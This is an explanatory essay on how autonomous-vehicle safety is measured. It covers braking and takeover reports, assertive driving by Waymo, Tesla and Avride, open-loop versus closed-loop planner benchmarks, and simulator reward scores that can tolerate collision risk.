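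A planner that never brakes harder than 4.9 m/s² would record no hard-braking events, regardless of what it braked for or failed to brake for. Route choice also affects the braking rate. Companies report total miles, not miles on roads with limits of 35 mph or more, so a company can lower its rate by testing on slow city streets. For takeovers, it was highway miles that made the rate look better.

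The new reports contain details that a hard-braking rate lacks. California DMV's *Braking Event Reporting Template* (2025) has fields for the distance and closing speed to the object that triggered the braking, and for the object's type, which can be "no recognized object". A cluster of events with no recognized object would suggest phantom braking. But the company enters what the software perceived, so if the software mistakes a shadow for a car, the report will list a vehicle. Zoox's unneeded braking for a real cyclist would similarly appear as braking for a vulnerable road user.

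The rule does not cover deployment, so Waymo does not have to report braking events from its commercial fleet, which drives far more than any test fleet. A bill in California's 2023–24 session, reproduced by LegiPlex, would have required companies to also report disengagements in commercial service, but that requirement did not take effect. A law signed in September 2026 will expand the state's reporting again. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) says that most of the law's requirements start in July 2028 and that the law mainly concerns vehicles that obstruct emergency services.

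### Using takeovers to find faults

Within a single team, takeovers have a large advantage over crashes because they are much more common. Based on Kalra and Paddock's figures, detecting a 20% improvement on a known rate requires driving far enough to expect roughly 123 events at the old rate. That is 65 million miles for police-reported crashes, but about 123,000 miles for city takeovers at one per 1,000 miles, which a modest test fleet can drive in a few months. Comparing two software versions takes more miles because both rates are uncertain.

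The comparison is only fair if both versions drive the same routes at the same hours. Safety drivers should have the same instructions for both and, where possible, not know which version they are supervising. Otherwise a driver who trusts the new version may wait longer to take over, which would make that version look better. Nobody's bonus should depend on the number of disengagements, and the team should be willing to let that number rise when testing moves to harder streets. Fenwick likewise advises companies to use their road miles for what they can't learn in simulation and to accept the extra disengagements.

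Recordings of takeovers are usually more useful than the count. Suppose engineers review 20 city takeovers and find that eight involved double-parked trucks, five involved late reactions to pedestrians, and seven were unneeded. After an update, the same route produces two takeovers for trucks, eight for late reactions to pedestrians, and seven unneeded ones. The total fell from 20 to 17, but the most dangerous group grew. The increase from five to eight could easily be chance, but engineers can replay all eight recordings in simulation to find out why the vehicle reacted late.

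## Assertive driving, humanlike driving and strict rule-following

An automated vehicle should obey the traffic code, behave as other people expect, and get its passengers where they are going. These aims can conflict, though people often merge them into one idea of good driving. A developer can measure legality by citations per mile, predictability by how often other road users have to brake or swerve, and progress by trip times. Tuning to any one of these metrics can make the others worse.

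### A merge, a four-way stop and a double-parked truck

Suppose a vehicle is joining a freeway with a limit of 25 m/s (56 mph), where traffic moves at 29 m/s (65 mph). If the vehicle keeps to the limit, a car 40 meters behind will catch up with it in 10 seconds unless that driver slows down. If it matches the traffic, other drivers hardly have to react, but the vehicle is speeding. If it waits for a very long gap, it might have to stop at the end of the ramp, which the drivers behind it would not expect.

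At a four-way stop, American traffic law generally gives priority to the car that arrives first and, in a tie, to the one on the right. In practice, the more assertive driver usually goes, Wall Street Journal reporter Katherine Bindley said in an NPR interview (WUKY, *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?*). A car that always gives way breaks no rule, but it makes slow progress and puzzles drivers waiting for it to take its turn. Edging forward makes its intention clearer, but two cars that edge forward, each relying on the other to stop, may collide.

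When a truck is parked in the lane beside a double yellow line, the rule against crossing the line conflicts with the rule against obstructing traffic. Waymo product manager Chris Ludwick gives this example in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025). Crossing can be dangerous. If the vehicle starts from rest, accelerates at 2 m/s², and needs 30 meters to get past the truck and back into its lane, the maneuver takes 5.5 seconds. An oncoming car at 12 m/s (27 mph) travels 66 meters in that time. The road must therefore be clear for at least 96 meters, and the truck may block the view.

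### Strict legality and human norms

The case for following traffic law strictly is that other people expect vehicles to obey it, and that one software version can repeat the same violation across thousands of vehicles. Marc Schreiber, a pedestrian whom Bindley interviewed, preferred Waymo's cars when they followed the law strictly. NHTSA has treated traffic violations as possible safety defects even when nobody was hurt. But as the parked truck shows, a vehicle can't always obey every rule at once.

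Waymo has argued for driving closer to human norms. "Being an assertive driver means that you're more predictable", David Margines, its director of product management, told the San Francisco Chronicle, according to SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025). This is plausible at a four-way stop, where other road users can't tell what a hesitant car will do, but it is a weaker argument for copying dangerous norms, such as speeding on residential streets.

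### Ranking the rules

Engineers can also decide in advance which rules a vehicle may break in order to follow others. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) builds on the "rulebooks" that Censi and colleagues proposed in 2019. A rulebook ranks rules by priority and scores how badly a path violates each one. Under a strict ordering, the planner compares paths on the top rule and considers a lower one only to break a tie.

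For the parked truck, the comparison might look like this, if blocking traffic counts as a violation only after 20 seconds:

| Path | Predicted collisions | Double-line crossings | Seconds of blocking beyond 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait 60 seconds for the truck to leave | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Wait 20 seconds, then pass on a clear road | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The vehicle waits if the rule against crossing the line ranks above the rule against blocking, and passes if engineers swap the two. The method doesn't determine which order is right, but a regulator can read the order and object to it. The definition of each violation matters just as much. If the top rule counted any collision risk above zero as a violation, the vehicle would probably never pass, because driving in the oncoming lane always carries some risk.

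Hajieghrary and colleagues, most of them at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, built a planner that only approximates a strict ordering of rules. It sorts rules into four tiers (safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency) and minimizes a total penalty, in which each tier's violation is squared and multiplied by that tier's weight. Safety has by far the largest weight. But if the weights were 10,000 for safety and 1 for efficiency, a safety violation of 0.01 would add 10,000 × 0.01² = 1 to the total, the same as an efficiency violation of 1. The planner can therefore accept a small safety violation in return for a larger gain in efficiency. Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge that such trade-offs between tiers are possible and that squaring makes the penalty for small violations close to zero.

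In simulations of 150 scenes from Waymo's recordings of real traffic, the planner's average compliance with 16 safety and regulatory rules was only 0.04 percentage points lower than that of a replay of the human driver. But its compliance was 2.3 points lower for speed limits and 2.1 points lower for staying on the drivable surface, mostly in scenes where it departed furthest from the human's path. A developer who tuned to the average could miss both declines. The planner does log, ten times a second, how far it breaks each rule, so engineers can trace which rules it broke and when.

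### Assertiveness within set distances

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, sets minimum distances and leaves the vehicle free to be assertive as long as it respects them. For a car traveling at speed v behind another at speed u, the minimum distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B),

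or zero if the result is negative. Here ρ is the response time of the car behind, a is the most it might accelerate before it responds, b is the least it will then brake, and B is the hardest the car in front might brake. If both cars stay within these assumptions, the one behind can always stop in time.

In the freeway merge, the car behind travels at 29 m/s. The distance it needs depends on how fast the automated vehicle pulls in ahead of it, and on the assumptions:

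| Assumptions | Vehicle merges at 25 m/s | Vehicle merges at 29 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 1 s, a = 2, b = 4, B = 8 m/s² | 111 m | 98 m |
| ρ = 0.5 s, a = 1, b = 6, B = 8 m/s² | 48 m | 35 m |

Matching the traffic's speed shortens the required gap by 13.5 meters under either set of assumptions, so by this measure the illegal merge is safer than the legal one. The choice of assumptions makes a much larger difference. Cars two seconds apart at this speed are 58 meters apart, so a vehicle using the first set would not merge between them, but one using the second might. Half a second is also an optimistic response time for a human driver who doesn't expect the merge.

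Under RSS, the argument about assertiveness therefore becomes an argument about how to set four numbers. A developer's claim that its vehicles never violate their RSS distances means little unless the developer also publishes those numbers. The distances also do not protect against a car that the sensors miss.

### Waymo's "confidently assertive" driving

Until 2025, Waymo's vehicles had a reputation for being too polite. By June of that year, the company's engineers had been testing more humanlike driving, partly so that passengers would arrive sooner, according to SFist. For example, a vehicle stopped at a crosswalk would start rolling once a pedestrian had nearly cleared the roadway. William Riggs, a University of San Francisco engineering professor who has been documenting the changes, saw "a lot more anticipation and assertiveness". Margines claimed that the changes had made the cars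 safer, but SFist had not seen the data behind this.

In December 2025 Ludwick told Bindley that Waymo had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand the service in San Francisco because the city is so busy. The cars will now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck. Ludwick said they are designed to respect the rules of the road, but he would not comment on specific violations. Bindley told NPR that Waymo did not intend to make its cars bend the rules.

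Bindley also collected examples from the street:

- In San Bruno, two police officers watched a Waymo make a U-turn past a sign that prohibited it.
- At a four-way stop in San Francisco, a Waymo set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, and seconds later changed lanes without signaling.
- Schreiber had just walked past the front of a Waymo in a crosswalk when it began to accelerate.
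- A resident relayed a friend's account of a Waymo that slowed at an intersection without fully stopping. Waymo says its cars are designed to come to a full stop.

A regular passenger, who had once spent several minutes stuck behind a double-parked car, was happier. She now thought Waymo's cars handled downtown at least as well as Uber drivers, though they sometimes passed very close to other vehicles.

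Only some of these examples fit Margines's argument about predictability. A car that promptly takes its turn at a stop sign is easier to predict than one that hesitates. Changing lanes without a signal is also humanlike, but it makes a car harder to predict. The examples are too few to show how often the cars behave in these ways, or how much of the behavior Waymo intended. Bindley reports the company's figure of 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, but it doesn't separate miles driven before and after the change, so it can't show whether the new style helped.

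### School buses

All 50 states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, as CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* notes. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a driverless Waymo in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus, close to students getting off. Given how many miles Waymo was driving, NHTSA thought other incidents were highly likely to have occurred. By December 5, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 20 incidents and Atlanta's had counted six. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) describes a letter in which the Austin district said a student was still crossing the road during one of its incidents.

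Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software included features to keep the vehicle from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a Waymo that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus as being in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove it on to clear the path. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to this behavior and no collisions.

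Waymo did not attribute the violations to its assertive driving style in that report. The style and the violations both involve a vehicle moving to avoid blocking others, but that does not show that the style caused the violations. The defect is closer to a problem with rule priorities. Waymo's new software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus, and the company installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and November 17, 2025.

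Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told KSAT that the updates had raised performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers". But Waymo received its 20th citation in Austin after it said it had fixed the problem, and more incidents followed in January.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one of these incidents. On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students. Four other vehicles then drove past the bus. The Waymo sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the Waymo drove past while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed, and there was no crash. This time the software stopped correctly and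 the human agent made the error, so an update that fixed only the fault in the recall would not have prevented the incident.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a formal inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it identified happened after November 17, 2025. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The timing of the incidents does not prove that the update failed. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, so the period after the fix is much longer, and some later incidents, like the one on January 12, may have had other causes. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records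 it and acts on it.

### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla explicitly allowed its FSD beta driver-assistance software to break a traffic rule by rolling through four-way stops at up to 5.6 mph. According to Tesla's recall report to NHTSA, the car could do this only if every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less, visibility was good, and it had detected no moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla reported no crashes or injuries from the feature, but disabled it after meeting with NHTSA and recalled nearly 54,000 cars in January 2022.

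Many human drivers roll through stop signs in the same conditions, so Tesla could reasonably call the behavior humanlike. But whether the car stops depends on what it detects. If its cameras miss a pedestrian at an otherwise empty intersection, it rolls through. A full stop would give it another second or two to detect the pedestrian.

Tesla later let owners choose among speed profiles. In October 2025 it added one called "Mad Max", which drives faster and changes lanes more often than the others. NHTSA was by then investigating FSD for running red lights and driving against the direction of traffic. The document opening that investigation covered an estimated 2.9 million cars and listed 58 incidents, 14 of them crashes, and 23 injuries. Those violations may come from perception or planning errors and have little to do with the chosen profile.

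In October 2026, NHTSA took up a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner supplied three links to videos. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) opens a review of whether to grant the petition and makes no finding that the allegation is true.

### Avride's lane changes

On May 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, which runs robotaxis on Uber's platform in Dallas. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) lists 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, with one alleged minor injury. Videos show Avride's vehicles changing lanes into other vehicles or into their path, failing to slow for vehicles ahead, and hitting stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. NHTSA wrote that this behavior "may indicate inappropriate assertiveness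 and insufficient competence".

If a vehicle is too assertive, seeing a car in the next lane and expecting it to give way, engineers can make it demand a larger gap. That change would not stop a vehicle from misjudging where the car is. Assertiveness also does not easily explain hitting a stationary object, which was never going to move. According to Carrier Management (2026), Avride said that a trained operator was on board in every case, that most of the crashes happened at low speed, and that other road users set off many of them.

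Avride recalled 223 vehicles in August 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) lists 21 incidents and gives the company's stated cause as "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence" in some situations. This description fits poor judgement better than deliberate boldness, though it is vague. The vehicles could swerve too suddenly for the operator to prevent a collision. Avride found the defect by reviewing the incidents alongside its records of disengagements and near misses, which is a good use of surrogate metrics.

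Avride's updates reached the whole fleet nine days before NHTSA opened the investigation. They restrict sideways maneuvers and block lane changes when the software identifies a potential conflict, which should reduce crashes in which the software detects the other car. But as with left turns, Avride would need to count crashes per lane change to tell whether the software is changing lanes more safely or just less often.

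### Evidence that humanlike driving helps

Experiments on humanlike driving seldom test Margines's claim. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?* (2017), Basu and colleagues had volunteers drive in a simulator and later ride in a simulated automated car that used several styles, including the volunteer's own. People preferred a more defensive style than their own, but tended to think the style they preferred was theirs. Passengers may therefore ask for a car that drives like them and then dislike how it drives. The study measured what passengers prefer, which may differ from what other drivers can predict.

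*Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (Schwarting et al., 2019) describes software that estimates how selfish or cooperative each human driver is from the way the driver moves. These estimates reduced the software's errors in predicting human drivers by 25%. Better predictions could let a vehicle merge assertively when the driver behind is likely to make room, but they do not show that the human driver can predict the vehicle.

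In the virtual-reality study by Zou and colleagues, pedestrians stepped out sooner when a light signalled that the cars would negotiate. But the study measured how long people waited, not whether they understood what a car would do.

A more direct test would be to show drivers recordings of an automated vehicle approaching a merge or a stop sign, pause each recording, and ask what the vehicle will do next. If drivers predicted the assertive version more accurately, that would support Margines's claim about predictability. It would not show that the assertive version is safer, because a driver can correctly expect a car to pull out and still have too little room to stop.

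### When "humanlike" and "progress" become targets

Without such evidence, a team may simply tune a vehicle to resemble human drivers, but human drivers have bad habits. When the Waymo in Austin passed the school bus on January 12, so did five other vehicles, and a metric based on what most drivers did would have given the Waymo a lower score for stopping. Hajieghrary and colleagues make a similar point about benchmarks that equate driving well with driving like a recorded human, which they call a form of Goodhart's law. Comparing a vehicle's violation rate with that of human drivers, as Peña did, is better than rewarding resemblance, but it sets a low standard wherever people often break the rule.

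Measures of progress can mislead in the same way. In the earlier left-turn example, a planner that accepts a shorter gap waits less but has more conflicts. A team judged on trip times or on complaints about blocked traffic would get the same credit for making the planner accept riskier gaps as for making it recognize safe ones sooner, because both shorten the wait.

Counting citations does not solve the problem, because the count depends on when police can issue them. Police in San Bruno pulled over the Waymo that made the illegal U-turn, but California law at the time did not let them cite a car without a driver, so the violation added nothing to Waymo's citation count.

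## Scores that compare a plan with a recorded human drive

Researchers often judge a learned planner by stopping a recorded human drive at some moment, having the software plan the next few seconds, and measuring how far the plan lies from the path the human took. This is called open-loop evaluation because the plan doesn't affect the software's later inputs. In closed-loop evaluation, the software drives, in simulation or on the road, so its actions affect the situations it encounters next.

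Open-loop tests are inexpensive and repeatable. Engineers also train many planners through imitation learning, which teaches a planner to reproduce recorded human driving, so the training target and the test score are nearly the same quantity.

### Displacement error

The usual open-loop score is displacement error, also called L2 error. If the plan puts the vehicle at point p̂ₜ at time t, and the human was at pₜ, the average over T moments is

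average displacement error = (1/T) × Σ ‖p̂ₜ − pₜ‖,

where ‖p̂ₜ − pₜ‖ is the straight-line distance between the two points. Lower is better.

Suppose a car two meters wide is traveling at 10 m/s toward a cyclist stopped 20 meters ahead, on the right side of the lane. The lane to the left is empty. The recorded driver moved one meter to the left and passed half a meter from the cyclist. The table compares three other plans with that drive.

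| Plan | Distance from the human after 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | Average error | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move only 0.4 m to the left | 0.3 m | 0.6 m | 0.3 m | 0.4 m | Clips the cyclist |
| Change to the empty lane | 1.5 m | 3.0 m | 3.0 m | 2.5 m | Passes with 3.5 m to spare |
| Brake at 4 m/s² | 2.1 m | 8.1 m | 17.5 m | 9.2 m | Stops behind the cyclist |

The only plan that hits the cyclist has by far the best score. Most benchmarks therefore add a collision rate, which measures how often the planned positions overlap with those of recorded road users. That would catch the error here, but the score and the collision rate together can still miss other dangers, such as leaving the road.

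### A planner that cannot see the road

Much of this research uses nuScenes, a set of 1,000 twenty-second scenes recorded mainly in Boston and Singapore. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested a network that received no camera, lidar or map data. Its 21 inputs were the car's last four positions and headings, its speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight.

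Zhai and colleagues' network had an average error of 0.29 meters, compared with 0.37 for VAD, a leading camera-based planner, and 1.03 for VAD's predecessor, UniAD. VAD had a lower collision rate than the network, 0.14% against 0.19%, but Zhai and colleagues point out that this gap amounts to two or three of 4,819 samples. They call their own network an "impractical toy" that could not drive on a real road.

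Part of its success came from the command. Following common practice, Zhai and colleagues set the command to "left" or "right" if the human driver moved more than two meters sideways in the next three seconds. The command therefore contained information about the recorded path used to score the plan, and adding it cut the error from 0.35 to 0.29 meters.

The UniAD comparison is also questionable, because *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) found that VAD's official code computes both metrics differently from UniAD's. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Li, Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring every planner with the same code. They also removed past positions from the blind network's inputs, since a human driver had produced them, and added a third metric, the share of plans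 that cross a curb or other road boundary.

| Planner | Average error | Collisions | Curb crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, with cameras and the car's own motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, with cameras and the car's own motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD, with blank camera images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| Blind network, with the car's own motion and the command | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
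| Keep going straight at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

VAD's plans depended mostly on how the car was already moving. When Li and colleagues gave the software blank images, it detected nothing, yet its displacement error rose by only nine centimeters. When they left the images unchanged and halved the speed given to the software, the error rose to 3.19 meters.

A planner that has learned to continue the current motion will match the human most of the time, because 73.9% of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead and a car seldom changes its speed or direction much within three seconds. The planner will fail when a child runs into the road, but such moments hardly affect the average score.

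### Improving the score and worsening the plan

A developer who selects designs by these scores may reject useful designs. Li and colleagues trained a simple camera-based planner with and without the task of mapping the road. Mapping raised the average displacement error from 0.55 to 0.96 meters and the collision rate from 0.59% to 0.89%, so a developer would probably drop it. But on turns, which make up only 13% of the test scenes, mapping cut the collision rate from 2.25% to 0.78%. It also reduced the overall rate of curb crossings from 4.26% to 2.60%.

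UniAD is a more direct example of a Goodhart effect. Its standard version includes a final step that shifts the planned path away from places where the software predicts other road users will be. The step lowered the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51%, which looked like a safety improvement until somebody measured curb crossings. The step had raised those from 1.72% to 7.83%, because nothing in it kept the path on the road.

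A plan can also score well on the curb metric by barely moving. When Li and colleagues set VAD's speed input to zero, it planned to stay almost still. Its curb-crossing rate fell to 1.23%, the lowest for any version of VAD they tested, while its collision rate rose to 7.98%.

### A simple rule against learned planners

The nuScenes results show that a planner can score well without seeing the road, but they don't show how it would drive. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compares open-loop and closed-loop scores on nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving.

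One of their planners was the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula more than twenty years old for following the car ahead. It sets the acceleration to

dv/dt = a × (1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²),

where v is the vehicle's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the car ahead, s\* the gap it should keep, a the maximum acceleration and δ a constant. On an empty road the vehicle accelerates until it nears v₀, and it brakes as the gap shrinks below s\*. The vehicle simply follows the center of its lane.

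nuPlan's open-loop score reflects errors in position and heading over eight seconds. Its closed-loop score covers collisions, leaving the road, progress, time-to-collision, speed limits and comfort. Both run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. In one version of the closed-loop test, other road users repeat their recorded movements, while in the other, vehicles react by following the Intelligent Driver Model themselves.

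| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, others replayed | Closed-loop score, others react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules, with a learned addition) | 84 | 93 | 92 |
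| The recorded human path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

The old formula had the worst open-loop score but beat every purely learned planner in closed loop. Dauner and colleagues designed PDM-Open, a planner that received only the route's center line and the car's own motion. It had the best open-loop score of any planner, even though it had no information about other road users.

The two scores also conflicted when Dauner and colleagues tuned the formula. Cutting its maximum acceleration from 1 to 0.1 m/s² raised its open-loop score from 38 to 48 but lowered its closed-loop score with reacting traffic from 77 to 54.

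The open-loop score can have little to do with how a vehicle drives. nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds of a plan to steer and accelerate. PDM-Hybrid takes the plan from PDM-Closed and alters only the later part to look more like what a human would do. This doubled the open-loop score from 42 to 84, but the vehicle drove exactly as before. Dauner and colleagues disclosed this change, which they made because the 2023 nuPlan challenge ranked teams by the average of all three scores. An early version of PDM-Hybrid won with 90, ahead of the runner-up's 87. Without the change, the average on their own test set would have been about 76.

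The closed-loop results also need some caution. PDM-Closed simulates 15 candidate paths and picks the best with a formula that closely resembles nuPlan's own score, so its closed-loop score of 92 partly reflects tuning to the metric. PDM-Closed also can't change lanes, and the simulator gave every planner perfect information about the surrounding objects.

### Why the two evaluations disagree

One reason is that small errors build up once the software is driving. Suppose a planner travels at 10 m/s, makes a new plan every half second, and each time steers one degree too far left, treating its latest heading as correct. An open-loop test restarts each plan from the human's position, so the plan is off by 0.17, 0.35 and 0.52 meters after one, two and three seconds, an average of only 0.35 meters. In closed loop, each plan starts from where the previous one left the vehicle. After five seconds,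 the heading is off by ten degrees and the vehicle is almost five meters to the side, outside its lane. Dauner and colleagues show PDM-Open leaving the road in a similar way after extrapolating its own mistakes.

The recording also contains only one answer where several may be valid. In one nuPlan scene, the Intelligent Driver Model chose a different lane from the human and drove safely, but got a low open-loop score. Hajieghrary and colleagues prove the general point with an example of two vehicles on an empty two-lane road. The vehicles drive identically, one in the recorded lane and one in the other, so every rule about safety, traffic law and comfort gives them the same result. Any score that includes closeness to the recording still ranks one above the other. Their planner nearly matched the replay of the human driver on safety and regulatory rules, but scored 10.1 percentage points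 below it on the two rules that measure closeness to the recording.

Other road users respond to what a vehicle does, and a recording can't show how they would have responded to a different plan. If the software plans to pull out in front of a car that the human driver let pass, nobody knows whether the other driver would have slowed down.

Closed-loop simulation only partly solves this problem. Dauner and colleagues found that replayed vehicles act too aggressively because they ignore the automated vehicle, while vehicles that react to it are unrealistically passive. Even the recorded human path scored only 80 when other vehicles reacted, probably in part because they no longer moved as they had around the human driver.

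### Where closeness to a human is informative

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *DriveE2E* that open-loop scores are more informative when the scenes are harder. They used roadside cameras to reconstruct 800 traffic situations at 15 Beijing intersections in the CARLA simulator, then trained and tested five planners on them, including AD-MLP, the blind network of Zhai and colleagues.

| Planner | Average error over two seconds | Routes completed without violations |
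|---|---|---|
| VAD | 0.89 m | 35% |
| MomAD | 0.98 m | 30% |
| UniAD | 1.08 m | 47% |
| TCP | 2.56 m | 10% |
| AD-MLP | 8.36 m | 1% |

In these scenes, displacement error identifies the two worst planners. It is misleading among the best three, where UniAD has the largest error but completes the most routes. When the vehicle had to stop at a red light, UniAD succeeded every time and VAD succeeded 23% of the time. An open-loop score may help a team reject a bad planner but not choose between good ones, which is the choice developers face late in a project.

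The blind network's error after two seconds was also suspiciously large, at 11.75 meters. If it had continued at its current speed while the human braked, accelerated or turned at 3 m/s², it would have been off by only six meters. Poor training may explain some of the network's error, so the contrast with nuScenes probably overstates the effect of harder scenes. Yu and colleagues also replayed the other road users' movements without letting them react, and still consider closed-loop tests essential.

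Waymo has stronger evidence that open-loop and closed-loop results improve together. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models of different sizes on up to 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. The models learned to predict how the car and the road users around it would move. As the researchers increased computing power, the training error fell along a power law, and both open-loop distance scores and closed-loop results in simulation improved. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a similar pattern in smaller models. In those trained by imitation, improvements in collisions, road departures and progress leveled off after about 20,000 scenes.

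These findings are compatible with those of Dauner and colleagues. Baniodeh and colleagues varied model size, data and computing power but kept the basic design, so a lower error probably meant that a model had learned more about traffic. Dauner and colleagues compared planners of very different designs, some of which could score well without information about traffic. A team can reasonably use open-loop error to check whether a larger version of the same model is learning. The relation may no longer hold once the team starts choosing designs, inputs or finishing steps by that error.

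### Letting people rate several paths

Researchers still use displacement error. *ReAL-AD* (2025) reports it on nuScenes, which it calls a key benchmark, but also includes closed-loop tests. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that displacement error alone is limited evidence of safe driving. Some newer benchmarks, such as NAVSIM, score a plan's simulated outcome instead of its distance from the recorded human drive.

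Waymo researchers still compared a plan with reference paths but allowed more than one good path. For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6.4 million miles of driving for rare situations, such as a falling scooter or a flock of birds on the road. After a manual check, they kept about 0.03% of the driving and published 4,021 segments. For key moments, experts rated three different five-second paths from 0 to 10, and at least one path had to score above 6. The Rater Feedback Score measures how well a plan matches the paths the experts preferred.

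In the cyclist example, experts could give high ratings both to changing lanes and to stopping, so neither plan would lose points for differing from the human's. The score also works where simulated outcomes are hard to compute, since nobody has to label the position of every bird. But a plan close to a highly rated path could still clip the cyclist. How often that happens depends on how much deviation the score tolerates, and half a meter would be too much here. The test is also still open-loop, so a planner that drifts out of its lane over five seconds of driving could score well on each separate plan.

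## Simulator scores used as training targets

Researchers now use benchmarks that simulate a plan's outcome, such as NAVSIM, to train planners as well as to test them. In *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) survey planners that first learn to imitate human drivers and then improve through further training, often reinforcement learning (RL). One common reward is the benchmark score itself, such as NAVSIM's PDM Score (PDMS). Yang and colleagues warn that fixed rules often fail to capture whether a lane change is natural or a vehicle yields at the right moment. A planner trained on a score also learns the trade-offs built into the score's formula.

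### How much collision risk PDMS tolerates

NAVSIM gives a planner recorded sensor data and asks for a path for the next four seconds. A simulated controller steers a model car along that path while other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score, as *S2Planner* (2026) gives it, is

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12.

- NC is 1 if the vehicle causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 0 if it hits another road user.
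- DAC is 1 if the vehicle stays on the drivable surface and 0 if it leaves it.
- EP is progress along the route, from 0 to 1. According to *DriveFuture* (2026), NAVSIM measures it against the distance that the rule-based planner PDM-Closed could safely cover.
- TTC is 1 if the vehicle keeps an adequate time-to-collision.
- C is 1 if acceleration, jerk and turning stay within comfort limits.

Suppose a planner can wait behind a cyclist and make 40% of the possible progress, or overtake and make all of it. If everything else is perfect, waiting scores (2 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.75. Overtaking scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if the vehicle hits someone, so its average score is 1 − p, where p is the probability of a collision. A planner that maximizes the average score will overtake whenever p is below 25%. It doesn't have to calculate p, because reinforcement learning averages the reward over many similar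 scenes.

A vehicle that took a 25% risk of crashing once every 1,000 miles would average 250 crashes per million miles, about 130 times Kalra and Paddock's national figure for reported crashes. The 25% is an upper limit, since an overtake that was too close would fail the TTC term and score at most 0.58 even without a collision.

NAVSIM's second version uses the Extended PDM Score (EPDMS):

The Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS) is calculated as NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × LK + 2 × HC + 2 × EC) / 16, where NC is no at-fault collisions, DAC is drivable area compliance, DDC is driving direction compliance, TLC is traffic light compliance, EP is ego progress, TTC is time to collision, LK is lane keeping, HC is history comfort, and EC is extended comfort.

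DDC stands for driving in the correct direction, TLC for obeying traffic lights, and LK for keeping to the lane. HC checks comfort over the recorded past and the simulated future together, and EC checks whether successive plans agree. Because progress has a smaller share of the total, the tolerated risk falls:

| Progress of the safe plan | PDMS | Risk worth taking for full progress | EPDMS | Risk worth taking for full progress |
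|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 42% | 0.69 | 31% |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 25% | 0.81 | 19% |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 8% | 0.94 | 6% |

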